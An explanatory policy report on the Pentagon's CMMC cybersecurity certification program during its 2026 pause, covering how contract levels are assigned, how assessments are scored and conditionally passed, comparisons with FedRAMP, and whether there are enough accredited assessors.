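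McLaughlin and Rishikof also object on legal grounds, because federal agencies generally have to give public notice and take comments before they change a binding rule. The two concede that the Pentagon can probably slow down a schedule it built into its own regulation. But they think it went further when it told officials to strip requirements from existing contracts and refused to consider any waivers, which the regulation lets officials grant case by case. They expect these steps to be the most vulnerable in court, although the Pentagon could avoid much of the problem in the future through a normal rulemaking.

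Assessment firms and contractors had also invested based on the published dates. The Cyber AB says about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, so the pause relieves some small firms but hurts others. Davies replied that money spent on security was not wasted, which is true of spending on safeguards but less true of spending on a certificate that contracting officers are not currently allowed to require.

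The Cyber AB's strongest evidence is its own experience. It assessed itself against SP 800-171 before DIBCAC did, and found its self-assessments less rigorous than the mock and official assessments that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB is the only accreditation body for CMMC, so it has a great deal to lose if outside assessment ends. But the mechanism it describes is plausible, and would inflate scores even at companies where nobody intends to lie.

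The critics have the stronger argument about costs. Most of what contractors complained about comes from the standard or from the Pentagon's labelling, and the pause changes neither. The pause does allow time to fix these problems, but its value depends largely on whether the Pentagon uses that time.

### Options under discussion

Davies wrote in July that the task force should find a framework to replace "prohibitive, third-party compliance models". Ramish and Prince took this as a hint that outside certification might not return in its current form. The options that emerged in October were more modest. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these include clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and a plainer explanation of which systems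 need protection.

Other ideas would take longer. The Pentagon could give companies credit for overlapping work under other security frameworks, change the time limits for closing certain gaps, or move from Revision 2 of SP 800-171 to Revision 3. The newer revision would address the complaint that the current one is outdated, but it might not save money. Ramish and Prince write that the burden has grown as the standard has evolved. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

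Experts outside the Pentagon disagree about how much to change CMMC. In MeriTalk's *CMMC pause divides cyber experts on compliance future*, some favor limited changes to certification, while others want the government to measure security outcomes instead.

CSIS favors loans or grants to help small firms with the upfront cost. It suggests ten-year loans that companies could repay through their contract rates, and cites existing state grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon. Before the pause, a provision in the proposed defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would have created a $50 million grant program for C3PAO assessments. That would cover the full cost for about 490 companies at the Pentagon's estimate of $102,000 each, or the assessor's fee alone for about 1,600.

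The review period ended on September 11. On October 30, Hive Systems described the task force's ideas as recommendations and options, with no approved changes and no new deadline. Phase 2 would have started on November 10, but program managers could still require no more than self-assessment on that date. The Pentagon appears to have announced no decision by early December 2026.

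## How a risk tier is assigned and who assigns it

The Pentagon, as the customer, chooses the CMMC level for each contract. The regulation behind the program, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), assigns this choice to a program manager (the official in charge of a purchase such as a new missile) or the office that needs the goods. The choice depends on the information that the contractor's systems will hold. The Pentagon names the level in the invitation to bid, so companies know what they will have to prove before they decide whether to compete.

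This choice greatly affects a company's costs, even when the security requirements stay the same. *Recapping CMMC Level 2*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cites Pentagon estimates that a small company would spend $32,819 every three years to assess itself at Level 2, or $100,293 if it needed an outside assessor. Neither figure includes the safeguards themselves. A program manager who asks for outside certification therefore adds about $67,000 to a small company's costs over three years.

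### How the Pentagon picks a CMMC level

The program manager first asks whether the contractor will handle CUI on its own systems. If the systems will hold only FCI, the contract requires Level 1. Any CUI raises the minimum to Level 2.

The type of CUI then determines who does the Level 2 assessment. The National Archives keeps a government-wide registry that sorts CUI into 20 groupings, one of which is Defense. According to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Level Determination*, a contractor with any CUI from the Defense grouping, such as controlled drawings of a missile fin, needs outside certification. A contractor whose CUI all comes from other groupings, such as patients' health records from a military clinic, may assess itself.

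Assigning Level 3 takes more judgment. The regulation generally reserves it for the Pentagon's "most critical programs and technologies." It also lists factors that program managers should consider when choosing any level: how critical the military capability is, the kind of program or technology, the threat of losing the information, and the harm that could follow if someone exploited weak security. The regulation gives no weights or cut-offs for these factors, so two managers with similar programs could choose different levels.

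The table compares the normal rules with the most that program managers may require during the suspension.

| Information on the contractor's systems | Normal rule | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCI only | Level 1, self-assessment | Level 1, self-assessment |
| CUI outside the Defense grouping | Level 2, self-assessment | Level 2, self-assessment |
| CUI in the Defense grouping | Level 2, C3PAO | Level 2, self-assessment |
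| CUI in the most critical programs | Level 3, DIBCAC | Level 2, self-assessment |

The third row matters most. Greenberg Traurig reports that the Pentagon expected about 37 percent of defense companies to need Level 2, with 35 percent needing outside certification and only 2 percent qualifying for self-assessment. About 19 of every 20 Level 2 companies would therefore have needed an outside assessor. The suspension made self-assessment, which had been a rare exception, the norm for companies with CUI.

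Even before the suspension, the type of assessment required could depend on competition as well as risk. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published in May, told program managers, who had discretion during Phase 1, to require outside certification only if market research suggested that enough qualified companies, including subcontractors, would be available to compete. Otherwise a company could assess itself, even if it held CUI from the Defense grouping. Managers could also accept a self-assessment at first and require a certificate when the government extended the contract.

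This was a sensible way to avoid a contract with no bidders, but it meant that a shortage of certified suppliers could lower the standard of proof. A specialized missile part that only two companies can make might get a weaker check than a common part with twenty possible makers, even though the specialized part may well be the one a foreign government wants to copy.

The Pentagon makes another exception for companies that handle CUI only on paper. It considers their risk lower and does not require a third-party assessment. A machine shop that works from printed drawings must still protect them. Before it scans one, the computer system that will hold the scan must meet the applicable CMMC requirements.

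### How FedRAMP divides the decision

In FedRAMP, the agency rates the risk of its own system, and the vendor decides how much evidence to supply about its cloud service.

Agencies rate their systems with a method from two federal standards, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, which FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* summarizes. An agency rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see information), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (the people who need it cannot get it). Each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), and the highest of the three applies to the whole system.

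Imagine an agency that publishes an online map of evacuation routes during wildfires. Anyone may see the map, so the agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality as low. If the site went down, people could still get directions by radio, though some would lose time, so it rates availability as moderate. If an attacker altered the map, families could drive into the fire, so it rates integrity as high. The overall rating is:

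max(low, moderate, high) = high

Averaging the ratings would have given a moderate rating and hidden the most dangerous failure. But by taking the highest rating, the agency could end up paying for strong secrecy on a map meant to be public. FIPS 200 deals with this by having agencies tailor the safeguards after they set the rating. An agency can also use a less protected cloud service for part of a high-impact system if it controls what information reaches that part.

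The switch to Classes A to D separated the vendor's label from the agency's rating, but people still confuse the two. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), describes the classes as levels of security, but FedRAMP rejects that reading in its guidance.

FedRAMP advises vendors without federal customers to start at Class A. It advises vendors whose customers already require certification to pick the lowest class that meets those customers' needs, and certified vendors to move up according to what their customers need and will pay for. The customer agency then compares the evidence with its own rating. It may use a Class B service in some high-impact systems if it adds suitable safeguards.

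FedRAMP introduced the new classes in stages. In 2025, it worked with early adopters of its faster 20x process on what became Classes B and C. In a July 2026 post, it scheduled 20x applications to open on August 3 for Class A and on August 31 for Classes B and C. It planned to pilot Class D, which has the heaviest evidence requirements, in late 2026 and to offer it formally in early 2027.

No FedRAMP class accepts a self-assessment alone. Even for Class A, the entry level, an applicant must have completed one of three reviews in the past 12 months: a SOC 2 Type II audit, an assessment under FedRAMP's older rules, or an assessment under GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments.

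SOC 2 audits vary in quality. FedRAMP acknowledged concerns about their reliability in *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (March 2026), but accepted them for Class A because it intended that class only for low-risk pilots and as a step toward a stricter class. It planned then to give vendors two years from their listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class. By July it was instead describing a 12-month deadline to begin moving up, starting once a vendor has a federal customer. A time limit matters because agencies may come to depend on a service they adopted as a trial. CMMC Level 1 has no such limit, so a company can assess itself indefinitely as long as it never handles CUI.

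### Why the company should not set its own tier

Under CMMC, a contracting officer may not award a contract to a company below the level in the solicitation, so a company cannot choose its own tier. If it could, it would have a reason to choose the cheapest.

FedRAMP gives vendors more freedom than CMMC does, but choosing a low class does not make the agency's system less sensitive. The agency can decide that the evidence is insufficient and buy from someone else. This protection is weaker than CMMC's because it relies on the agency to turn down a cheap and convenient service.

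Defense contractors also have some influence, because they can refuse work that involves CUI, ask for paper copies, or keep controlled files on a separate network. These choices reduce the cost of assessment and leave attackers fewer places to find the information, so they are loopholes only if the company misdescribes its systems.

Both programs also let companies learn their tier before the assessment begins, because the tier does not depend on what the assessor finds. A CMMC level depends on the information and the program, and a FedRAMP class depends on the evidence the vendor has agreed to supply. A company can therefore budget for the right kind of assessment, and nobody can move it to an easier tier after a bad result. Setting the tier before the assessment may be harder with an AI model, since developers may not know what the model can do until someone tests it.

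### When officials mislabel information

CMMC's procedure for choosing a level works only if someone has correctly identified the CUI, so the inconsistent marking that contractors complained about this summer also makes that choice less reliable.

Marking mistakes can put a company in the wrong tier. If an official leaves a controlled drawing unmarked, the program manager may ask for Level 1, and the machine shop may store the drawing on a network with 15 safeguards instead of 110. If the official marks harmless material as CUI, a shop that needed only Level 1 may have to meet all 110 requirements. An official who is unsure will probably mark too much, because the supplier pays for an unnecessary label while the official may take the blame for a leak.

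Contractors have to do some of the labelling themselves. Greenberg Traurig advises them to look for information they generate from CUI as well as the files they receive. A shop that measures a finished missile fin and records its dimensions may have created a new controlled document that no government official has seen. The customer still chooses the level, but in a case like this it relies on the company to recognize that the document is controlled.

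According to DefenseScoop, contractors and others who gave feedback suggested that the Pentagon enforce disciplined marking in its program offices, mark individual portions of documents and publish standard guidance on common types of data. Portion marking could be especially useful to small firms. If only three pages of a 200-page specification are controlled, a firm could keep those three on a protected system and let its staff use the rest normally. Program offices would have to do the marking, however, and the 2019 audit found that contracting offices did not always know which of their contracts involved CUI.

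### When prime contractors ask for too much

Even when officials label information correctly, a prime contractor may require Level 2 from a subcontractor that holds no CUI. CSIS compares this to an insurance policy and reports that some government solicitations have included the same requirement.

The prime contractor is not the company being assessed, so it has no reason to pick a tier that is too low. It does have a reason to pick one that is too high, because it gets the extra assurance while its supplier pays most of the cost, at least until the supplier raises its prices or gives up defense work. Taking the decision away from the assessed company therefore prevents understated tiers but not overstated ones.

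The official rules also raise the requirements for some subcontractors. If the prime contract requires a C3PAO assessment, Greenberg Traurig says, a subcontractor that handles CUI under it needs one too. For example, a firm that processes only health records for a missile maker's clinic could assess itself if it worked for the Pentagon directly, but as a subcontractor it would normally need an outside certificate. When the prime contract requires Level 3, the subcontractor's minimum is lower, an outside assessment at Level 2, unless the government gives more specific instructions.

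CSIS suggests discouraging primes from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 would do. That will be difficult while primes face their own compliance risks and cannot tell which files the government considers sensitive. Better marking would help, because a prime that knows which drawings are controlled can work out which suppliers will need them.

### What the label leaves out

The Pentagon's announcement of the final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), ties CMMC's levels to the "type and sensitivity" of information. In practice, the choice between self-assessment and assessment by a C3PAO depends almost entirely on type. A drawing of a bracket for an old truck and a drawing of a new missile's guidance system can both fall in the Defense grouping and so require the same assessment, although the missile drawing is surely more valuable to spies.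 The missile work can require Level 3, but only if a program manager judges the missile to be among the most critical programs.

A simple label has the advantage that program managers can apply it quickly, companies can predict it, and the Pentagon does not have to reveal to attackers which unclassified projects it worries about most.

The label also doesn't depend on how good the company's security is. Two machine shops with the same drawings get the same kind of assessment, even if only one has a security team. The Pentagon can send DIBCAC to investigate if it has reason to doubt a company's CMMC status, but only after the company has gone through the normal process. It would be hard to take weak security into account earlier, because the Pentagon would have to check the company before deciding how thoroughly to check it. It could use low self-reported scores to choose companies for extra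 checks, but that would reward companies for inflating their scores.

Factories are a larger gap. Davies complains that CMMC neglects them, and the assessment rules support that complaint. The regulation defines "operational technology," the computers that control physical equipment, but treats these computers as specialized assets. According to Greenberg Traurig, a company must list these assets in its records, but assessors do not test them against the Level 2 requirements.

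CMMC's levels mostly reflect the harm from what FIPS 199 calls a loss of confidentiality. Suppose a company makes the only suitable fuse for a missile and holds nothing more sensitive than delivery dates. It belongs at Level 1, even though an attacker could stop production of the missile by shutting down the company's machines. Moving the company to Level 2 would do little to prevent this, because the Level 2 assessor would not test the machines either.

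## How an assessment is scored and when gaps may be left open

Once a contract names a CMMC level, the company must identify which of its systems the assessment covers and then show that those systems have every required safeguard. At Level 2 the procedure is largely the same whether the company assesses itself or hires a C3PAO, so contractors still have to follow it during the pause.

### Drawing the boundary

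The program rule in the Federal Register sorts a company's equipment into categories, which determine how closely an assessor looks at each item. The table shows how they apply to a machine shop that cuts missile fins from controlled drawings.

| Equipment | Category | What a Level 2 assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation that opens the drawings | CUI asset | Checks it against all the Level 2 requirements |
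| Firewall that protects the workstation | Security protection asset | Checks the requirements relevant to its job |
| Office laptop on the same network, which staff may not use for drawings | Contractor risk managed asset | Reads the company's description and makes a limited check if something looks wrong |
| Milling machine that loads the drawings | Specialized asset | Reads the company's description |
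| Guest Wi-Fi on a separate network | Out of scope | Nothing, though the company must be ready to justify leaving it out |

The laptop is the most debatable case. The shop does not have to move it to a separate network as long as company policies and practices keep the drawings off it. If the assessor doubts those policies, the limited check must not add materially to the length or cost of the assessment. This keeps assessments affordable, but an intruder who takes over the laptop can try to reach the workstation from it, even if the drawings are kept off the laptop.

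The milling machine gets even less attention. DIBCAC does test such machines at Level 3, but no new contract can require that testing during the pause.

### Checking one requirement at a time

The assessor starts from the system security plan, in which the company describes its safeguards. According to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a company without an up-to-date plan gets no score, because the assessor cannot complete the assessment.

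The 110 requirements break down into 320 statements called assessment objectives, as Agile IT's *Prepare for CMMC Level 2 Assessment* explains. Assessors check the objectives by examination, interview and test. Examination covers a company's system configurations as well as its written policies, according to Continuum GRC's *CMMC and Level 2 Assessment Guidelines*.

NIST's assessment procedure sets four objectives for multifactor login. The company must identify its privileged accounts, which can change how a system works. It must also use multifactor login for privileged accounts at the machine, for privileged accounts over the network, and for ordinary accounts over the network. An assessor might read the login policy, ask an administrator how new employees get their second factor, and watch someone try to log in with only a password. If that attempt succeeds on an ordinary account over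 the network, the company has not met the requirement, even if it meets the other three objectives.

The evidence has to be final. An assessor may not accept a draft policy or working papers, so a company can't pass by showing what it plans to adopt.

The assessor marks each requirement "met," "not met" or "not applicable," and "not applicable" counts as met. For example, a company with no publicly accessible systems does not lose points on the requirement to separate such systems from its internal network.

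A requirement also counts as met despite two kinds of shortfall. An "enduring exception" covers equipment that cannot feasibly comply, such as some test equipment, if the company describes it in the security plan along with any measures that reduce the risk. A "temporary deficiency" is a fixable problem that typically arises after the company puts a safeguard in place. For example, a company may have to patch its encryption software before the government has validated the patched version. The company must review the problem and show progress in correcting it.

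Both provisions are reasonable, since no network stays in perfect condition for three years. But they also let a lenient assessor excuse a safeguard that was never really in place, and a company assessing itself has a reason to be lenient.

A company that hires a C3PAO can also contest a bad result by offering more evidence that it meets a requirement. It can do this during the assessment and for 10 business days afterwards, if the C3PAO has not delivered its report and the new evidence does not undermine requirements already marked as met.

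The Pentagon receives much more detail from a C3PAO than a company has to supply about itself. The C3PAO uploads the result for every objective and a list of the evidence files with their hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether anyone has altered a file. For a self-assessment, the company need only submit an overall score, some information about the systems covered, and whether it has a remediation plan. The company must keep its evidence for six years in either case, but during the pause the Pentagon may have to ask for that evidence to learn what a score is based on.

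### How the points work

A company that meets every Level 2 requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement costs 5, 3 or 1 points:

score = 110 − (5 × unmet five-point requirements) − (3 × unmet three-point requirements) − (unmet one-point requirements)

eCFR assigns five points to requirements whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI. It assigns three where the effect would be "specific and confined," and one where it would be limited or indirect. By its lists, 42 requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. The security plan has no point value.

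The remaining two requirements, multifactor login and encryption, are the only ones that earn partial credit. A company loses five points if it has no multifactor login, and three if it has it only for remote users and privileged accounts. It loses five points if it has no encryption where the standard requires it, and three if its encryption lacks federal validation.

A company with a security plan and nothing else would therefore score:

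110 − (44 × 5) − (14 × 3) − 51 = −203

The scale is the one the Pentagon has used to score contractors since 2020, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. Under CMMC, however, a low score can now keep a company from winning a contract.

### Passing with gaps

A company that meets all 110 requirements gets final Level 2 status. One that falls short can get conditional status, a temporary pass, if it lists its gaps in a remediation plan and satisfies three conditions in the program rule:

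- It scores at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 points.
- Every gap is worth one point, except that the company may also be using encryption that lacks federal validation.
- It has a security plan and meets five other requirements, which cover connections to outside systems, information posted in public, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and control of keys and other access devices.

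A company cannot postpone its visitor log, even though the log is worth only one point. This is probably because the log is one of five one-point requirements that also belong to Level 1, which allows no gaps. The other Level 1 safeguards are worth three or five points at Level 2, so a company cannot postpone those either. A company with missile drawings must therefore have all the basic protections expected of one that holds only delivery schedules.

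Suppose a company has 22 gaps, each worth one point and each of a kind it is allowed to fix later. Its score is 110 − 22 = 88, and 88 ÷ 110 = 0.8, so it passes conditionally. With one more such gap, it would score 87 and fail.

A second company has only three gaps. It does not scan its systems for known flaws (five points), gives some employees more access than their jobs require (three), and lets employees plug in memory sticks with no known owner (three). It scores 110 − 5 − 3 − 3 = 99 but gets no status because it may not postpone fixing any of the three. A third company, whose only gap is that ordinary employees log in with just a password, scores 107 and also gets no status.

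The score is thus a poor guide to whether a company will pass. Apart from the encryption exception, a single three-point or five-point gap is disqualifying, so the difference between them does not affect the outcome. In effect, a company may postpone any of 46 one-point requirements, plus validated encryption, as long as the gaps total no more than 22 points.

### The 180-day limit

The company has 180 days from the date of its conditional status to close every gap and complete a second assessment covering only those gaps. If the company is seeking outside certification, a C3PAO must do this closeout assessment. If the company assessed itself, it also does its own closeout, and the Department of War says it must do so in the same manner as the original assessment. Final status lasts three years from the conditional date, so closing the gaps late does not extend it.

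The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) lets contracting officers award contracts to companies with conditional status. For example, a machine shop that gets conditional status on March 1 has until August 28 to close its gaps, and it could win a contract in July. If it misses the deadline, its status expires, and it cannot win new contracts that require Level 2 until it earns a new status. The Pentagon can use the ordinary contractual remedies on the July contract, but the shop may already have the drawings by then.

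The program rule's section on remediation plans also does not expressly bar a company from assessing itself again and putting the same gap on a new plan. If the Pentagon allowed this, a company could have a year to close the gap instead of 180 days.

Level 1 has no conditional status. A company must fully meet all 15 requirements, and it records a simple pass or fail.

Before a company can reach Level 3, a C3PAO must have found that it meets every Level 2 requirement. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, each worth one point. A company needs at least 80 percent, which rounds up to 20 points, to pass conditionally, so it can postpone up to four requirements. Seven of the requirements cannot be postponed, including those for a security operations center, an incident response team and protection for specialized equipment such as factory machines. DIBCAC checks within 180 days that the company has closed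 the gaps.

### The older plans and FedRAMP's deadlines

According to DoD (2023), the Pentagon's proposed CMMC rule, the remediation plans contractors used before CMMC had no enforceable end date and could cover "any" SP 800-171 requirement not yet implemented. A contractor could therefore postpone multifactor login as well as minor requirements like keeping a visitor log.

The new minimum is high by industry standards. The average score in the CyberSheath survey was 51, which is 37 points short of a conditional pass. Ramish and Prince say accounts from small businesses suggest that many are still far from full compliance.

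Under FedRAMP's traditional process, a cloud vendor has 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one, and it reports its progress monthly. CMMC requires a company to fix its serious gaps before it gets any status and gives it 180 days to fix all the others.

The two sets of deadlines cover somewhat different problems, so CMMC is not simply six times more lenient than FedRAMP. Many items on a cloud vendor's list are newly discovered software flaws, which appear constantly even in a well-run service. A defense contractor with a similar flaw might be able to treat it as a temporary deficiency and lose no points. CMMC's 180 days apply to safeguards the contractor should already have had in place.

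PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defense contractors, pointed out another inconsistency in its comments to the Pentagon this summer. Cloud services with FedRAMP authorization have open remediation plans by design, but a service that seeks to qualify as "equivalent" for defense work is not allowed any. PreVeil wants assessors to have discretion over non-critical gaps. It has a commercial interest in that change, but it is hard to see why an equivalent service should have to meet a stricter standard than an authorized one.

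### Do the points match the risk?

Most of the five-point requirements deserve their weight, including those to limit who can use a system, scan for known flaws and control removable media. A company that neglects these gives an intruder an easy way to get in or carry files out.

The difference between one point and three matters most, because it determines what a company may postpone, and some requirements seem to have the wrong weight. Scanning for flaws is worth five points, but repairing them according to the risk they pose is worth only one. Scanning doesn't protect anyone if the company leaves most of the flaws unrepaired, as one contractor in the 2019 audit did. That contractor would probably have failed a separate five-point requirement to correct flaws promptly, so the overlap between requirements makes up for some of the odd weights.

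Protecting the confidentiality of stored CUI is also worth one point, though it is arguably the purpose of the whole standard. Here too, other requirements, such as those on access and encryption, provide some of the same protection.

One reason for the oddities is that the weights partly follow NIST's division of its requirements into "basic" and "derived". Every basic requirement except the security plan is worth three or five points, so only derived requirements are worth one. NIST drew the basic requirements from a general federal standard and the derived ones from a more detailed catalog. Detailed requirements are often, but not always, less important than general ones.

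The point total also doesn't reflect how gaps combine. Companies must protect their activity logs from tampering and set an alert for when logging fails, and each requirement is worth one point. A company that meets neither loses two points and can still pass conditionally, even though an intruder could switch off logging, erase the record and leave unnoticed. Two unrelated one-point gaps would lower the score by the same amount but do much less harm.

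The score also does not usually reflect how widespread a problem is. Except on the two requirements that allow partial credit, a company that fails to meet a requirement on one computer loses as many points as a company that fails to meet it on all of them. A company that satisfies 319 of the 320 objectives can fail the assessment because of the one it missed.

The regulation justifies the weights by describing the likely effect of each gap, and cites no data on which gaps attackers have used. The points are best read as a rough expert ranking. They can keep companies with glaring weaknesses from passing, but a company that scores 95 is not necessarily safer than one that scores 90.

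### Whether conditional passes are a good idea

The main argument for conditional passes is that they keep useful suppliers in the market while those suppliers close a few minor gaps. MeriTalk reported that Davies named "complex regulatory timelines" among the burdens that push small firms and critical suppliers out.

Some lawyers think the rule is too strict to help much. Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule*, written before the rule was final, suggests that the one-point requirements companies can postpone may be the easiest to meet, and so need postponing least. It also warns that 180 days will pass quickly.

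The two requirements that contractors struggle with most, multifactor login and validated encryption, partly support this. A company that already uses some other encryption can postpone the validated kind, but it cannot postpone any part of multifactor login. On the other hand, the mobile code requirement that many of Sera-Brynn's clients misread is worth only one point, and six months should be ample time to correct a misreading.

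The argument against conditional passes is that people get used to known gaps. This happened under the old plans, when even a Missile Defense Agency official treated a written plan as compliance. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard now.

CMMC's version avoids the worst of this because it keeps serious gaps off the plans and gives companies a reason to close the rest. It is a reasonable compromise when an outsider checks the closeout. It is weaker during the pause, when the company that found its own gaps also decides whether it has closed them, and its eligibility for new contracts depends on that decision. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by having DIBCAC check a sample of closeouts, or by withholding the most sensitive files until a company has final status.

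Hive Systems says the Pentagon's task force has discussed changing the time limits for closing certain gaps, among other options. A longer limit would make most sense for encryption, because a company may need new products. It would be hard to justify for a missing log alert, which an administrator could probably set up in an afternoon.

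## Who the assessors are and whether there are enough of them

A C3PAO's assessment can determine whether a contractor is eligible for a contract, so the Pentagon needs some assurance that C3PAOs are competent and honest. It gets this from a chain of organizations, each checking the next.

### The chain of trust

The CMMC Program Management Office, on the staff of the Pentagon's chief information officer, oversees the program and sets the requirements for assessors. The Cyber AB, the program's accreditation body, authorizes the assessment firms, known as C3PAOs. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* allows only one accreditation body at a time. According to GAO, the Cyber AB works under a "no-cost" contract signed in November 2020. It charges C3PAOs application and activation fees, so it depends partly on money from the firms it supervises.

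The Cyber AB must meet ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the Pentagon gave it until at least December 2026. Until it meets that standard, it can "authorize" assessment firms (C3PAOs) without formally accrediting them. Authorized firms can already issue certificates, and they have 27 months from authorization to meet a separate standard.

DIBCAC checks each C3PAO's computer systems against the same 110 requirements that the C3PAO will apply to its clients. An assessor's own security matters because its files describe the weak points of many defense contractors, which would be very useful to a spy. A C3PAO cannot get a conditional pass, so it fails if it misses a single requirement. DIBCAC also assesses the Cyber AB every three years.

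DIBCAC checks whether a firm can protect information, but not whether its staff have the training and experience to judge someone else's network.

FedRAMP's 3PAOs get their accreditation separately, outside the Cyber AB's system.

### Training and teams

A separate organization trains and certifies individual assessors. It was a subsidiary of the Cyber AB until December 2025, when the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional association, would take over. The Cyber AB, which authorizes assessment firms, therefore no longer owns the organization that certifies their staff.

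The table combines the requirements in eCFR's *§ 170.11 CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* with those for the entry-level role.

| Role | Minimum experience | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Certified professional | None beyond training and an exam | Advises companies, or helps on an assessment under supervision |
| Certified assessor | 3 years in cybersecurity, 1 in assessment or audit | Judges whether a company meets the requirements |
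| Lead assessor | 5 years in cybersecurity, 5 in management, 3 in assessment or audit | Leads the team |

Certified and lead assessors also need a recognized professional qualification, and everyone on an assessment has to pass a background investigation.

eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires each assessment team to have a lead assessor and at least one other certified assessor. A certified assessor from outside the team must review the work before the C3PAO sends its results to the Pentagon. Each assessment therefore needs at least three certified assessors, though the reviewer may spend much less time on it than the other two.

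### Who pays, and what the independence rules cover

The contractor chooses its C3PAO, usually from the Cyber AB's online marketplace, and pays the fee. This gives the C3PAO a reason to be lenient. If it fails a machine shop over a disputed requirement, the shop may hire someone else next time and tell other shops to do the same.

The rules deal more directly with a different conflict, in which assessors judge their own advice. Nobody may take part in a company's certification assessment if they helped it prepare for CMMC within the previous three years. People and firms in the program must also disclose conflicts of interest in writing. Employees and directors who leave the Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year.

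Infosec Institute's *C3PAO certification guide* explains that a firm can still advise some clients and assess others. It might help one machine shop write its security plan and then assess another. The three-year ban also discourages a C3PAO from selling advice to a company it has just certified. Certificates last three years, so the C3PAO would probably have to turn down that company's next assessment.

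None of this removes a C3PAO's incentive to please the contractor that pays it. The appeals process does little to counter that incentive, because a contractor can appeal a result it thinks is too strict, first to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB, but has no reason to appeal an easy pass. The main protections are the second reviewer, the detailed results sent to the Pentagon, and the risk that a dishonest C3PAO will lose its authorization.

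The Pentagon could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning each contractor a C3PAO, even if the contractor still paid. A C3PAO would then gain less from a reputation for leniency. But contractors could no longer shop around on price, and cost is already their main complaint.

### The inspector general's audit

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (DoD OIG, January 2025) examined 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. It checked whether each had met the 12 requirements for authorization, which included insurance, background checks and the DIBCAC assessment.

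The Cyber AB could not produce a signed agreement and code of conduct for two of the 11. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it changed computer systems. It also had not verified that the person in charge of quality control at four of the 11 had the required certification. The chief executive thought this person did not need technical skills, and the Pentagon had never put the requirement in writing.

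The Cyber AB had not adequately checked whether any of the 11 had the right staff. When a firm said that an assessor or quality lead was an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that an address can keep working after an employee leaves and does not show the employee's job.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three prospective C3PAOs. They agreed with nearly all of its conclusions but thought two of the three firms should have failed a requirement to disable inactive accounts. One firm had only two employees and had not defined how long an account could go unused. DIBCAC's assessors passed it because they thought it met the intent of the requirement. DIBCAC's parent agency later conceded this was a mistake. The agency disputed the other finding, saying the firm's cloud service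 did not allow the shared accounts the auditors were worried about.

Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) called the audit's findings "critical weaknesses". That is fair for the staffing checks, since an assessment means little unless someone qualified carries it out. But the auditors examined how C3PAOs got their authorization, not how they assessed contractors, so the findings do not show that C3PAOs were passing companies that should have failed.

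Some of the evidence in the audit is reassuring, because the government check evidently kept out at least one firm that was not ready to assess others. In December 2022, DIBCAC found that a prospective C3PAO had not adequately implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. The firm appealed without sending supporting documents, and DIBCAC upheld its finding.

The auditors blamed the failures on the Pentagon's lack of a process for checking the Cyber AB's authorizations. The Pentagon replied that its contract and the international standard already provided for quality assurance. The auditors were not satisfied, partly because the Cyber AB did not yet have to meet that standard.

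Other problems were easier to fix. The Cyber AB confirmed that it now had signed agreements from every authorized C3PAO, and the final CMMC rule requires quality reviewers to be certified assessors. DIBCAC planned to recheck a quarter of its C3PAO assessments from the previous two years, but the auditors wanted it to retest the inactive-account requirement at every authorized firm. When the audit came out, the Pentagon had not agreed to steps the auditors considered sufficient for five of the ten recommendations.

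### How many assessments each team would have to do

Davies told reporters that there was a shortage of assessors and put their number at roughly 100, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). But her figure counted assessment organizations, which employ several assessors each.

In December 2025 there were 92 C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, put the number of companies expected to need outside certification at roughly 80,000. Since a certificate lasts three years, the annual workload once the program was fully running would be:

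80,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 26,700 assessments a year

633 ÷ 3 = 211 teams of three

26,700 ÷ 211 ≈ 126 assessments per team each year

With about 250 working days in a year, each team would have to finish an assessment every two working days.

This calculation assumes that all 80,000 companies seek certification, that their assessments are spread evenly over three years, and that every certified assessor does this work full time. It leaves out repeat visits to check that companies have closed their gaps. Sharing quality reviewers between teams would help somewhat. If each of the 290 lead assessors worked with one other assessor, each team would have about 92 assessments a year, or one every two and a half to three working days, and only 53 assessors would be left to review the work of all the teams.

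A week per assessment is more realistic, since DIBCAC's visits typically took that long in its early years. If each of the 211 teams completed 50 assessments a year, they would do 10,550, about 40 percent of what the program would need. Meeting the full demand at that speed would take about 1,600 certified assessors, two and a half times the number in December 2025.

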